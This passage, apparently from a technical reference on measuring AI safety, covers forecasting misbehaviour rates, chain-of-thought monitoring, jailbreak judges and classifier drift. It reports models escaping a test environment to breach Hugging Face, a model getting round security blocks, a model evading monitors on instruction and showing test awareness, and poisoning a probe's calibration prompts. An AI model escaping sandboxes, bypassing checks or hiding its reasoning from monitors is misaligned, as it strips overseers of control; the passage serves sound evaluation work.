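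Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between predicted and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the assumption that rates stay the same.

The researchers registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. They then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April, without having seen the outcomes. In the final analysis, the simulation estimated rates better than Challenging Prompts did (p = 0.047), but that analysis includes a correction made after the outcomes were known, so the researchers don't treat the result as confirmatory. The same comparison gives p = 0.13 for the forecasts made before release.

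### Where the forecasts fail

To find the source of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 write new replies in its own production conversations. Because the model and the conversations were unchanged, any difference from the real rates had to come from the test set-up. The set-up caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect set-up, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5, even though the forecasts relied on conversations with an older model. The researchers suspect their sampling software, which differed from the production version and which they have since fixed.

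Tools make the test harder to run because an agent's next step may depend on files, websites or services that have changed since the original conversation. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses. They tested the simulation on OpenAI employees' use of Codex, the company's coding agent. A judge model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one in 11.6% of cases at first, and in 49.5% once the simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to network services. Random guessing would give 50%, although a better judge might still see a difference.

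Detecting rare failures takes far more data. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of one million has about a 10% chance of containing it. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's production traffic had a similar limit. It covered about 700,000 conversations and relied on the assumption that the auditing system would detect any new problem that appeared at least ten times. A sample of that size from the hypothetical service described earlier, where one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, would contain about seven harmful exchanges, which is fewer than ten.

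Old conversations also can't show what people will ask once a model gains a new ability or tool. Calculator hacking was the only significant new fault the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. A later audit of simulated replies from GPT-5.1, where the behaviour first appeared, showed that the method would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but it covers only one fault, and a fairly common one.

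The same grader scored replies before and after release, so accurate forecasts don't prove that the underlying rates are right. If the grader missed half of all hateful replies both times, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly, but both would be half the true rate.

Outsiders can run a cheaper version of the method, with some loss of accuracy. When public WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 replaced recent private data, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. WildChat still correctly predicted which of two models would behave better 64% of the time. Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. For the behaviours where the grader normally reads it, the error on WildChat rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1 when it was hidden, a difference that could be due to chance.

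### What the 20% pays for

A monitor can't catch incidents in runs it doesn't read, so extending it to more runs can help more than improving it. If half of all incidents occur in monitored runs and the monitor's recall is 90%, it catches 45% of all incidents. Raising recall to 99% would increase this to 49.5%, while monitoring every run at the original recall would increase it to 90%.

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a test of hacking skills escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published that August, describes how the company then extended its monitoring. Until then, OpenAI had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest, which were internal use of its most advanced models and those models' reinforcement-learning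 runs, in which a model learns by trial and error. It did not monitor all other training and inference runs that used tools. The post doesn't say whether monitors covered the test that led to the breach.

The new rules require monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI extended the requirement to all inference with tools for Astra after concluding on 7 August that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company applied similar monitoring to all tool use by outside customers when it released Astra in September.

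OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much compute as the inference it monitors, with large differences between workloads. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that customers will not be charged for it, and that OpenAI did not disclose what share of its total compute it monitors. Monitoring would add 2% to the total if that share were a tenth, and 10% if it were half. Anthropic's figure of about 1% isn't comparable, because it is for a misuse check on exchanges with users, whereas OpenAI's system follows whole sequences of an agent's actions and reasoning.

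This system is also a cascade, in which classifiers read the model's activations at every token and pass anything suspicious to increasingly expensive automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system surfacing a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Neither time limit applies to incidents that the first classifiers miss, and OpenAI's post gives no miss rate for them.

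### More computation for a weak monitor

A developer can also spend more on each check by letting a small monitor reason for longer. Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested this at OpenAI in 2025 as part of a study of how well monitors can tell what a model is doing. They scored each monitor by multiplying two rates:

score = recall × (1 − false positive rate)

Random guessing gives a score of 0.25. Unlike F1, the score doesn't depend on how common misbehaviour is, but it can hide a large number of false alarms. In this reference's first worked example, lowering the cheaper classifier's threshold would raise its score from 0.80 to 0.94, but would also raise its false flags from 10,000 to 111,000 a day.

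Guan and colleagues found that a weak monitor often did better when it reasoned for longer. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), reports results for o4-mini, a small reasoning model, as the monitor. Its score rose faster with extra reasoning when it could read the monitored model's chain of thought than when it saw only actions and answers. Larger and more capable models were generally better monitors, so extra reasoning by a small model makes up for only part of the difference.

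Developers can also use the extra compute on the model being monitored. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model that reasons for longer can nearly match a larger one that reasons briefly, and is easier to monitor. Asking a model follow-up questions about what it had just done also made it easier to monitor, mainly because its reasoning about the questions revealed more than its answers did. Developers can ask these questions only in suspicious cases. Most of these gains depend on a chain of thought that reveals what the model is doing, and Astra's reveals less.

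### Half as many flags from a model that is harder to monitor

Before releasing Astra, OpenAI simulated its use by having Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each continue the same 54,218 past internal coding tasks. A monitor rated any misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers acts that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. The monitor flagged Sol 73 times at level 3 or above and Astra 34 times, or 53% fewer. If the two models were equally likely to be flagged, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

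The same system card reports that Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain evidence of misbehaviour. Astra also sometimes avoided detection when researchers instructed it to. Since the monitor judged misalignment from the chain of thought, the fall in flags could reflect better behaviour, weaker detection or both. The invented numbers below exclude false alarms and show three ways flags could fall from 73 to 34.

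| | Serious acts | Recall | Flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 100 | 73% | 73 | 27 |
| Astra, if only behaviour improved | 47 | 73% | 34 | 13 |
| Astra, if only detection weakened | 100 | 34% | 34 | 66 |
| Astra, if both changed | 68 | 50% | 34 | 34 |

Results from other OpenAI tests suggest that Astra's behaviour did improve. In these tests, failure depends on what the model does, regardless of what it writes in its reasoning. When a security check had blocked an action, Sol tried to get round the block in 5% of runs and Astra in none. After meeting a warning or an access restriction, Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In simulated office work without the usual instructions about asking permission, 18.8% of Sol's runs and 3.4% of Astra's had harmful side effects.

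The pattern of flags also suggests that the monitor had not simply become worse at everything. Flags at levels 1 and 2 fell by only 30%, and flags for searching for passwords and other credentials rose. Severe damage may also be visible in a model's actions even when its reasoning shows no sign of it. OpenAI's tests indicate that monitors can detect many highly destructive acts from a model's actions, though subtler ones, such as deliberately poor work, are much harder to tell from honest mistakes.

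Astra may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. Its reasoning showed signs of this in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol after excluding every task where either model showed such signs. But this filter relies on the chain of thought too, so it would miss suspicions that Astra didn't write down. Apollo Research, an outside group that tested Astra for deception, found signs of test awareness in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how long the model reasoned. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its own tests were not substantial evidence either way.

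The improvement was not universal either. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, the model attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs. When they ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected its behavior.

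The most direct way to separate differences in the models' behaviour from differences in detection is to measure the monitor's recall on each model. Researchers could collect serious acts by Sol and by Astra, confirmed independently of the monitor through file changes, access logs or human review, and count how many the monitor flags. If they also measured the false positive rate for each model, they could use the correction formula given earlier to estimate the true rates from the flags.

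OpenAI could also check both sets of simulated tasks with a second monitor that is given only the actions. If that monitor also found about half as many serious acts by Astra, weaker detection from the chain of thought probably would not explain the whole drop.

Reviewing unflagged tasks would be slower, but would also catch acts that both monitors miss. In the invented example, a random sample of 5,000 of Astra's unflagged tasks would contain about one serious act if Astra's behaviour had improved and detection had not changed, and about six if detection had weakened and its behaviour had not changed.

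## Language-model judges in place of human graders

When OpenAI's monitor flagged half as many serious acts by a new model, it was unclear from the count whether the model had improved or the monitor had weakened. Most research on jailbreaks has the same difficulty. Researchers collect thousands of answers from a model under attack, far more than experts can read, and use a language-model judge to decide which ones are harmful. A bad judge can make a weak attack look strong or an unsafe model look safe.

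According to Mu (2026) in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, the first jailbreak studies searched each answer for a refusal phrase and counted every answer without one as a successful attack, even if it contained nothing useful. In 2023 and 2024 several teams used language models as judges instead. Some trained models for the job, such as Llama Guard and the HarmBench classifier, while others gave a general-purpose model a scoring guide, as StrongREJECT did. Developers typically checked these judges against human labels on a fixed set of outputs and reported high agreement.

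*A Coin Flip for Safety*, an audit published in March 2026, argues that the agreement between language-model judges and human graders breaks down when the judges grade outputs from real attacks. That loss would come from transfer, because the same judges are grading different outputs.

### The March 2026 audit

The audit covers three such changes. Attacks can produce garbled or oddly worded answers. Each victim model (the model under attack) has its own writing style. Some subjects, such as subtle propaganda, are harder to judge than others, such as explicit violence.

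The researchers took 100 of the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a public collection, and gave them to four open models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. They used five attack settings, ranging from asking the plain question repeatedly to an automated method with up to 10,000 attempts per request. People then rated 6,642 of the outputs from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. The research team rated 2,370 itself and hired labellers for the other 4,272. In a check of 90 hired ratings, the team agreed with 95% of them on whether the output was harmful.

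Four judges (Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, LlamaGuard-3 and the HarmBench classifier) graded the same outputs. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, where random guessing would be right half the time, their average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a figure caption. Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and victim model. When the question was asked directly, the HarmBench classifier correctly graded 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Moving the threshold wouldn't have helped much, since JailJudge's AUROC on Llama's outputs ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack, where 0.5 is chance.

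Asking several judges and trusting them when they agree does not reliably fix this. On several requests in the audit, which measured agreement with an entropy-based score, the judges were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of outputs overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that all the other judges got wrong. If the judges' errors were unrelated, these three would have been about as accurate on those outputs as they were overall, so the judges evidently share weaknesses.

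### What the audit's sample leaves out

The audit's main claim, that judges do little better than chance, depends heavily on which outputs people labelled. The researchers first ran every output through a trained version of StrongREJECT and sent human labellers only those it marked as harmful, to avoid spending the budget on obvious refusals. By the paper's counts, 1,437 of the 6,642 labelled outputs (22%) were harmful and 5,205 (78%) were harmless. The paper prints these two percentages the wrong way round, but it also says that ratings become rarer from 1 to 5, which supports the counts.

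An invented example shows the effect of this selection. Suppose a set of attacks produces 10,000 outputs, of which 300 are harmful. StrongREJECT flags 240 of the harmful outputs and 870 of the harmless ones, so about 22% of its flags are correct, as in the audit. It classifies 9,070 outputs correctly, an accuracy of 91%. A second judge whose verdicts all matched StrongREJECT's would also be 91% accurate. But if it were tested only on outputs that StrongREJECT flagged, half of them harmful and half harmless, it would flag them all and its measured accuracy would be 50%.

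The near-chance accuracy therefore describes hard, selected cases, and the judges could still be accurate on everything else. It is still a problem for anyone who planned to use a second judge to filter out the first one's false alarms, because these four judges could barely do that.

The 22% figure is more useful than the coin-flip result. It means roughly four in five of the successes StrongREJECT reported in these tests weren't real. The figure would be different for other attacks, because an attack that involves more attempts gives the judge more chances to err. With a false positive rate of 0.1%, 10,000 harmless answers to one request would produce about ten false positives, and researchers usually count an attack as successful if the judge flags any answer. In one of the audit's comparisons, the method with the most attempts had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected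 for false positives and the lowest afterwards.

To make that allowance, they multiplied the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful outputs that the judge missed. The full sum is:

true rate = share flagged × precision + share not flagged × harmful share of the unflagged

In the invented example, the first product is 0.111 × 0.216, or 2.4%. The true rate is 3%, and the difference comes from 60 harmful outputs among the 8,890 that StrongREJECT did not flag. Although these make up less than 1% of the unflagged outputs, omitting them lowers the estimate by a fifth. The audit has no labels for unflagged outputs, so it can detect when a judge inflates a success rate but not when a judge deflates one.

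Some of the same judges did much better in Mu's comparison, published in September 2026, which tested six judges on two existing sets of human labels. On the first set, which has 400 answers, including refusals, the HarmBench classifier was right 88.3% of the time. The best judge, JADES, was right about 92.3% of the time. It splits a harmful request into smaller questions, scores the answer on each and adds up the scores.

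The second set has 330 answers and no refusals so, like the audit, it lacks the easiest cases. JADES judged 95.2% of them correctly, which works out to 10 false alarms and 6 misses. Calling every answer harmless would score 78%, since only 73 were harmful. Removing refusals is therefore not enough to reduce a good judge's accuracy to chance. Selecting outputs that another judge has flagged is a harsher test, and the audit also used different judges, attacks and victim models. Most of the victim models in Mu's data are old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. JADES's developers also built the first of the two sets, although JADES did even better on the second, which came from a rival.

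### Correcting a reported rate

To work out how far off a judge's figure is, a developer needs labels for both flagged and unflagged outputs. *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a small set of these. The paper tests a defence for models that take spoken questions, using a 7-billion-parameter judge trained on human verdicts. People who couldn't see the judge's verdicts labelled 500 outputs from five models.

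| | Judge: harmless | Judge: harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Human: harmless | 271 | 43 |
| Human: harmful | 3 | 183 |

The judge agreed with the human graders on 90.8% of outputs. It flagged 183 of the 186 harmful outputs, a recall of 98.4%, and passed 271 of the 314 harmless ones, a specificity of 86.3%.

Written in these terms, the Rogan–Gladen correction given earlier is

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

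The judge flagged 226 of the 500 outputs, or 45.2%. The correction gives (0.452 + 0.863 − 1) ÷ (0.984 + 0.863 − 1) = 0.372, which matches the 37.2% that the humans called harmful. The match is guaranteed because the error rates came from the same 500 outputs. The formula is useful only when a developer applies those error rates to new outputs that humans have not labelled.

An overestimate of eight points may seem tolerable, but it grows as harm becomes rarer. For a system that truly gives harmful answers 2% of the time, the same judge's correct flags and false alarms would together come to

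0.984 × 0.02 + 0.137 × 0.98 = 0.154

or about 15%, and only one flag in eight would be correct. Comparisons between systems suffer too. A defence that cut the true rate from 10% to 2%, a fall of four fifths, would lower the reported rate from 22% to 15%, a fall of less than a third.

### When the error rates change with the system

The correction works only if the judge's error rates stay the same across systems, and the results in *SARSteer* show that they can differ even within one paper. On one benchmark of 520 harmful requests, the judge flagged none of the answers from Kimi-Audio, one of the five models, even without the defence. At a false positive rate of 13.7%, it should have raised about 71 false alarms, and the correction would give an impossible true rate of −16%.

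A likely reason is that false alarms depend on how a model refuses. In all 43 false alarms, the model refused and then explained why the request was dangerous or suggested something legal. The judge apparently flagged the discussion of the topic, which a one-sentence refusal leaves out.

Lin and colleagues conclude that their judge overstates harm and so, if anything, understates the benefit of their defence. This holds only if the judge errs equally often with and without the defence, which can't be checked from the published counts because they combine the two cases. Suppose a defence leaves the true harm rate at 20% but makes refusals shorter, and this lowers the judge's false positive rate from 13.7% to 3%. The reported harm rate would fall from 31% to 22% even though the defence had prevented no harm.

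The judge flagged 45% of the 500 outputs, but on the paper's main benchmark it flagged about 24% on average across the same five models, with and without the defence. The researchers may therefore have drawn a sample with more flagged outputs than usual. If so, the false positive rate in ordinary testing would be nearer 6%, and the system with a true rate of 2% would appear to have a rate of 7% or 8% instead of 15%.

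Another judge with nearly the same overall agreement errs in the opposite direction. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that the research group FAR.AI ran in July 2026 on the safeguards of several leading models. Three automated evaluators, all using the small model GPT-5.4-mini, had to agree before an answer counted as harmful. One compared the answer with a rubric listing the harmful details it would need to contain, an approach borrowed from Anthropic's red-teaming. The evaluators agreed with human labels on 89.0% of 600 answers. Their false positive rate was 2.3%, but they missed 23.6% of the harmful answers.

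The table applies each judge's published error rates to systems with different true rates.

| True rate | Reported by the judge in *SARSteer* | Reported by FAR.AI's evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| 2% | 15.4% | 3.8% |
| 10% | 22.2% | 9.7% |
| 37.2% | 45.2% | 29.9% |
| 75% | 77.2% | 57.9% |

FAR.AI's evaluators also did worse in some subjects than others, missing 11.4% of harmful answers about hacking and 33% of those about biology. In FAR.AI's test, an attack counts as universal if the evaluators mark it as successful on at least 75% of the requests in a subject. If misses were spread evenly, an attack that truly worked on every biology request would score about 67% and wouldn't count. The misses probably aren't spread so evenly, since the evaluators did find universal attacks in biology on an older model. A single correction for all subjects would raise the biology figures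 too little and the hacking figures too much.

### Judges that overlook harm

Small judges without special training can miss nearly all compliant answers. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight language models grade the same 900 answers from each of two victim models, using the same instructions. The judges labelled each answer as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. The table shows the share labelled as compliance, which most studies report as the attack success rate.

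| Judge | Qwen 2.5 7B's answers | Gemma 3 12B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.7% | 0.9% |
| Qwen3 8B | 7.1% | 5.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.2% | 7.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 14.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 19.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 22.7% | 17.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 18.2% |

Only the judge changes here, so the loss comes almost entirely from the substitution. Someone who replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash with Llama 3.1 8B to save money would conclude that the Gemma model had resisted all 900 attacks. The usual check, the agreement rate, wouldn't have revealed the problem, since the two judges agreed on 78.0% of the answers. A judge that labelled every answer a refusal would have done almost as well, because Gemini called 71.6% of them refusals. The result can't be corrected either, because Llama's sensitivity is zero and its specificity is one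 when measured against Gemini's labels, which makes the denominator of the correction formula zero.

The small judges mostly mislabelled harmful answers as "evasion". The instructions described evasion as retreating into fiction, general education or disclaimers without giving harmful detail, and many attacks produced harmful answers in those styles. Gemini found 41 compliant answers framed as fiction across the two sets. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B recognised none of them as compliant, while gpt-oss-20b recognised 37.

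Size doesn't fully explain the difference, since gpt-oss-20b found slightly more compliance than the much larger model in the same family. Bin Safi suspects that the small judges failed because they had to answer with a single word, without reasoning first, but hasn't tested this. The study also didn't include small judges trained for the task, and the one in *SARSteer* had the opposite fault. Superficial features misled both kinds of judge. The trained one flagged harmless refusals because they mentioned dangerous topics, while the untrained ones passed dangerous answers because the framing was harmless.

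Two studies from 2025 deliberately changed the style of answers. *Know Thy Judge*, by Eiras and colleagues, found that style alone could raise a judge's miss rate by up to 24 percentage points, according to Bin Safi's summary. *Safer or Luckier?*, by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, added an apology to the start of answers, which shifted judges' preferences by up to 98%. This second figure measures which answer a judge prefers, not a miss rate. Both results suggest that a developer could improve a model's safety score by training it to sound apologetic, without intending to cheat.

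Newer and specialised judges also disagree. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of attacks that span several messages, compared Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B with gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, and the attack success rates they gave differed by about 30% on two of the victim models. Bin Safi also cites a 2026 study by Gao in which general-purpose judges had high precision and erratic recall, almost the reverse of what the audit found for StrongREJECT. Whether a judge overstates or understates attack success seems to depend on the judge and the outputs it grades, so readers can't adjust all published success rates in the same direction.

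### What better numbers cost

The most dependable remedy is to have people label a sample of outputs from every system tested, including some that the judge passed. The earlier calculation of the true rate then needs no error rates from other systems. Suppose the judge from *SARSteer* flags 15.4% of a new system's outputs, and people read 200 flagged and 200 unflagged ones. If they find 26 harmful outputs among the flagged and none among the unflagged, the estimate is 0.154 × 0.13, or 2.0%. Because only 200 flagged outputs were read, this estimate has a margin of about 0.7 points either way. Up to 1.5% of the unflagged outputs could also still be harmful, which could add 1.3 points to the total. People would have to read about 850 unflagged outputs, and again find none harmful, to reduce that possible addition to 0.3 points.

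At two minutes each, the 400 labels take about 13 hours, and the larger sample takes 35. A company testing one model before release can manage that, but an academic group comparing ten defences on four models would need more than 500 hours even with the smaller sample. Labelling answers on dangerous topics costs more because it calls for experts. FAR.AI's labellers weren't subject specialists, so they judged whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was right.

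*A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends collecting several flagged outputs for each request instead of stopping at the first. If 22% of flags are correct and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of N flagged outputs is truly harmful is

1 − 0.78^N

This gives 22% for one output, 71% for five and about 96% for thirteen. Getting more outputs means running the attack for longer, which takes more computation, and a well-defended model may never produce thirteen. The errors also aren't independent. On the requests where the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong, all thirteen flags may repeat the same mistake. A person would still have to read the outputs, which for 100 requests means up to 1,300 outputs, or 43 hours.

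The audit also provides a set of 41 requests on which judges do better, with an average accuracy of 70%. The set is free to use, but 70% is still poor on a balanced set. The researchers chose the requests partly by how well these same judges had done on them, so other judges may improve less. A test limited to harms that are easy to judge also doesn't measure how well judges handle other harms.

Bin Safi proposes another free check: printing how often each judge used each label. If a judge labels 180 answers evasive and none compliant, there is clear reason to read some of the evasive ones. But the check can detect only a judge that has almost stopped using a label. When several judges grade the same answers, the formal version of the check applies only if another judge gives that label to at least a tenth of them, so it can't show that a judge is reliable on a model that rarely complies.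 A structured judge such as JADES reduces errors in the grading itself, but needs several steps for each answer where a simple judge needs one.

Human labels also contain errors. In Bin Safi's study, two people labelling the same answers with six categories agreed on 85% of them for one victim model and 79% for the other. People found compliance in 27% and 28% of answers, far more than Gemini did on the same ones, though with margins of error of more than ten points. The results also depend on how the categories are defined. When someone asks how to steal card data and the model explains how to protect it, the answer could count as a refusal or as an evasion. That choice alone moved the share of answers that weren't refusals by 8.9 points. No later event settles whether an answer was harmful enough to count, whereas in breast screening a cancer that turns up later can show which reader was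 right.

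## Classifiers left in place while traffic and models change

A filter can lose recall even if nobody changes it. Users bring new topics and longer prompts, attackers switch to methods that work and share them, and the developer updates the model behind the filter. A pilot has labelled data that would show this loss, but the labelling budget usually ends with the pilot. After that, the operator can count flags and have reviewers check them, but neither measures how much harmful content the filter misses.

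An invented example shows how stable these figures can look during a severe decline.

| | Harmful attempts per month | Recall | Correct flags | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| A year later | 1,900 | 50% | 950 | 950 |

Misses have risen nineteenfold, but the operator still sees 950 correct flags. If the number of false flags hasn't changed, precision hasn't either. It would be a coincidence for correct flags to stay exactly the same, but the number of attacks and the share missed do tend to rise together, because attackers who find a method that gets past the filter use it more and tell others about it.

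### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measured how fast a fixed detector's performance declines. Providers don't publish their traffic, so the researchers assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated between February and December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, and about 3,000 of the jailbreaks come from a website where users voted for prompts that worked. The researchers drew ten jailbreaks a day from that website. They drew roughly half based on total votes, to imitate novices who copy a well-known jailbreak, and the rest based on how fast the votes were growing, to imitate users who follow the latest trend.

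The detector was a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the first month's labelled prompts. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months and averaged about 4%.

Retraining every week on all the data so far cut the average miss rate to 0.3%, whether people or the previous week's detector labelled the new prompts. Having people label all of the roughly 540 new prompts a week would have taken 18 hours, at two minutes each. At the hypothetical service with 10 million exchanges a day, labelling everything would take more than 40,000 reviewers. Labelling with the previous week's detector needs only computation, although the training set grows each week.

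### When a detector can label its own training data

Self-labelling works as long as last week's detector recognises most of this week's attacks. A new jailbreak usually shares some wording with older ones, so the detector flags it, and its new wording enters the training set with the right label. The next version can then recognise attacks that differ slightly more from the originals. New attacks in this dataset differed little from earlier ones. The 3,000 website samples reuse only 74 templates, each combined with many different harmful questions, so a template the detector learned one week often came back later. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers did not adapt to the detector.

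When the detector misses an attack, the attack enters the training set as a harmless example, and the next version becomes more confident that such prompts are harmless. *ADAPT*, a 2025 paper on malware detection, calls this self-poisoning and notes that malware drifts more often than harmless software does. If attacks on language models also drift more often than harmless prompts, most wrong labels will be missed attacks.

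Several attempts to save money made self-labelling less effective. With only one week of human labels at the start, the self-trained detector missed 2.5% of jailbreaks at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 2.0% for a detector that was never retrained. Retraining only every two months raised the miss rate to 3.7%. Piet and colleagues ran most of these tests once, and the average for the detector that was never retrained has a margin of two percentage points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

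The type of model had a much larger effect. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 1%, with a month of human labels at the start. TinyLlama has about a third as many parameters as the Llama model.

| Detector | Never retrained | Retrained on its own labels | Retrained on human labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, all layers trained | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3B, only a final classification layer trained | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
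| TinyLlama | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

TinyLlama misses only 0.1 points more than the larger model with new human labels, but 5.2 points more without them. A developer who compared the two while labels were still arriving would therefore see almost no loss from using the smaller model. It is a good saving only for an operator who keeps paying for labels, and one who wants to stop labelling should pay for the larger model.

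Real attacks are also rare, an obstacle the study did not test. Jailbreaks make up a sixth of its dataset, so at a false positive rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of the prompts the detector labels harmful are jailbreaks. At the hypothetical service, the validated classifier's false flags outnumber its correct ones by about 100 to 1, so about 99% of the training examples labeled harmful would be harmless. The operator would need a much stricter threshold for training labels, or people to check the flags before they are used for training.

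Self-labelling also fails when an attack is completely new. Piet and colleagues tested two automated attack methods, GCG and AutoDAN, that were absent from the dataset. The self-trained detector caught 14% of the GCG prompts and 10% of the AutoDAN prompts that drew a harmful answer. It would have labelled the rest harmless and trained on them.

A second system, active monitoring, caught 79% and 51%. It tests what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. When an answer looks harmful, a language model separates the harmful question from the text around it. The system then puts ten other harmful questions into that text and sends the resulting prompts to a small model. If the answers cover at least five kinds of harm, the text counts as a jailbreak. This requires ten extra model calls for each suspicious answer but no human labels. Its false positive rate is about 1%, so Piet and colleagues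 suggest using it to alert analysts rather than to label training data automatically.

### When the guarded model is updated

A classifier that reads text can keep running unchanged when the guarded model is updated, but a probe is more vulnerable because the update changes the activations it reads. In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier similar to a probe. It reads embeddings, the lists of numbers a language model uses to represent text. They trained it to recognise toxic online comments, then added random noise to the test embeddings without changing the classifier.

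The classifier's AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, the level of chance. Its mean confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and it was more than 80% confident in 72% of its errors. This kind of classifier is confident when an item lies far from the boundary between toxic and harmless. Noise can move an item far onto the wrong side of that boundary, so the classifier is wrong but still confident. An operator who tracked mean confidence, which needs no labels, would have had little warning.

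The noise was artificial, however, and probably much larger than the paper suggests. Sahoo and colleagues describe it as 2% of the embedding's length, enough to turn the embedding by about one degree. But their formula for random noise adds an independent error of about 0.02 to each of at least 896 numbers, and the errors accumulate:

length of the noise = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6

The embedding has a length of 1, so noise of this size would turn it by about 31 degrees. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, they showed that a very large disturbance breaks the classifier. They acknowledge in an appendix that real updates may behave differently.

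Real updates do less damage to a probe's ability to rank prompts. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes on two open models and tested them after twelve kinds of update. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to make it cheaper to run, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54% of cases, depending on the method, but the median fall in AUROC was only 0.04 to 0.06. Recall at a 1% false positive rate fell by a median of 10 points for the probe that detects harmful requests. That figure is rough because the test set had at most 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% false positive rate amounts to one or two prompts.

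New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was still in the activations but in a different form. Duan also repaired the old probes without labels by running the same prompts through the old and new models and learning how the activations had changed. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

A probe can still rank prompts well when its threshold is no longer suitable. If an update raises every score by the same amount, the ranking and therefore the AUROC stay the same, but more harmless prompts exceed the threshold. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless prompts and kept it while replacing the model with a later public version. Across 18 such tests on 16 updates, AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the false positive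 rate at least doubled in ten tests and at least halved in one. Eight of those ten tests were among the first nine. The second nine used different kinds of update and a different prompt format, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. At the hypothetical service, false flags would rise from about 100,000 a day to 1.5 million, which the operator would notice within hours. A fall in the rate is easier to miss because it looks like an improvement.

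The operator can repair this inexpensively by running saved harmless prompts from the pilot through the updated model and moving the threshold until it flags 1% of them again. In Shire and Kim's first nine tests, this brought the average false positive rate back to within 4% of its target. But the operator has to protect the saved prompts from tampering. With 1,000 of them, the threshold sits at about the tenth-highest score, so anyone who can add ten harmful prompts with very high scores can push it above the scores of nearly all real attacks. When the researchers tried this, the probe flagged less than 2% of harmful prompts.

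An operator who rents a classifier may not know when it changes. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) cites Pozzobon's 2023 study of the Perspective API, which scores text for toxicity. The API's scores changed enough between evaluation periods to alter the ranking of the language models being tested.

### Monitoring scores

Leong, who tested monitors under token limits, also tested a way to detect changes in traffic without labels. The monitor compares a classifier's latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed sample from an earlier period, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

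D = largest difference, at any score, between the shares of the two samples at or below it

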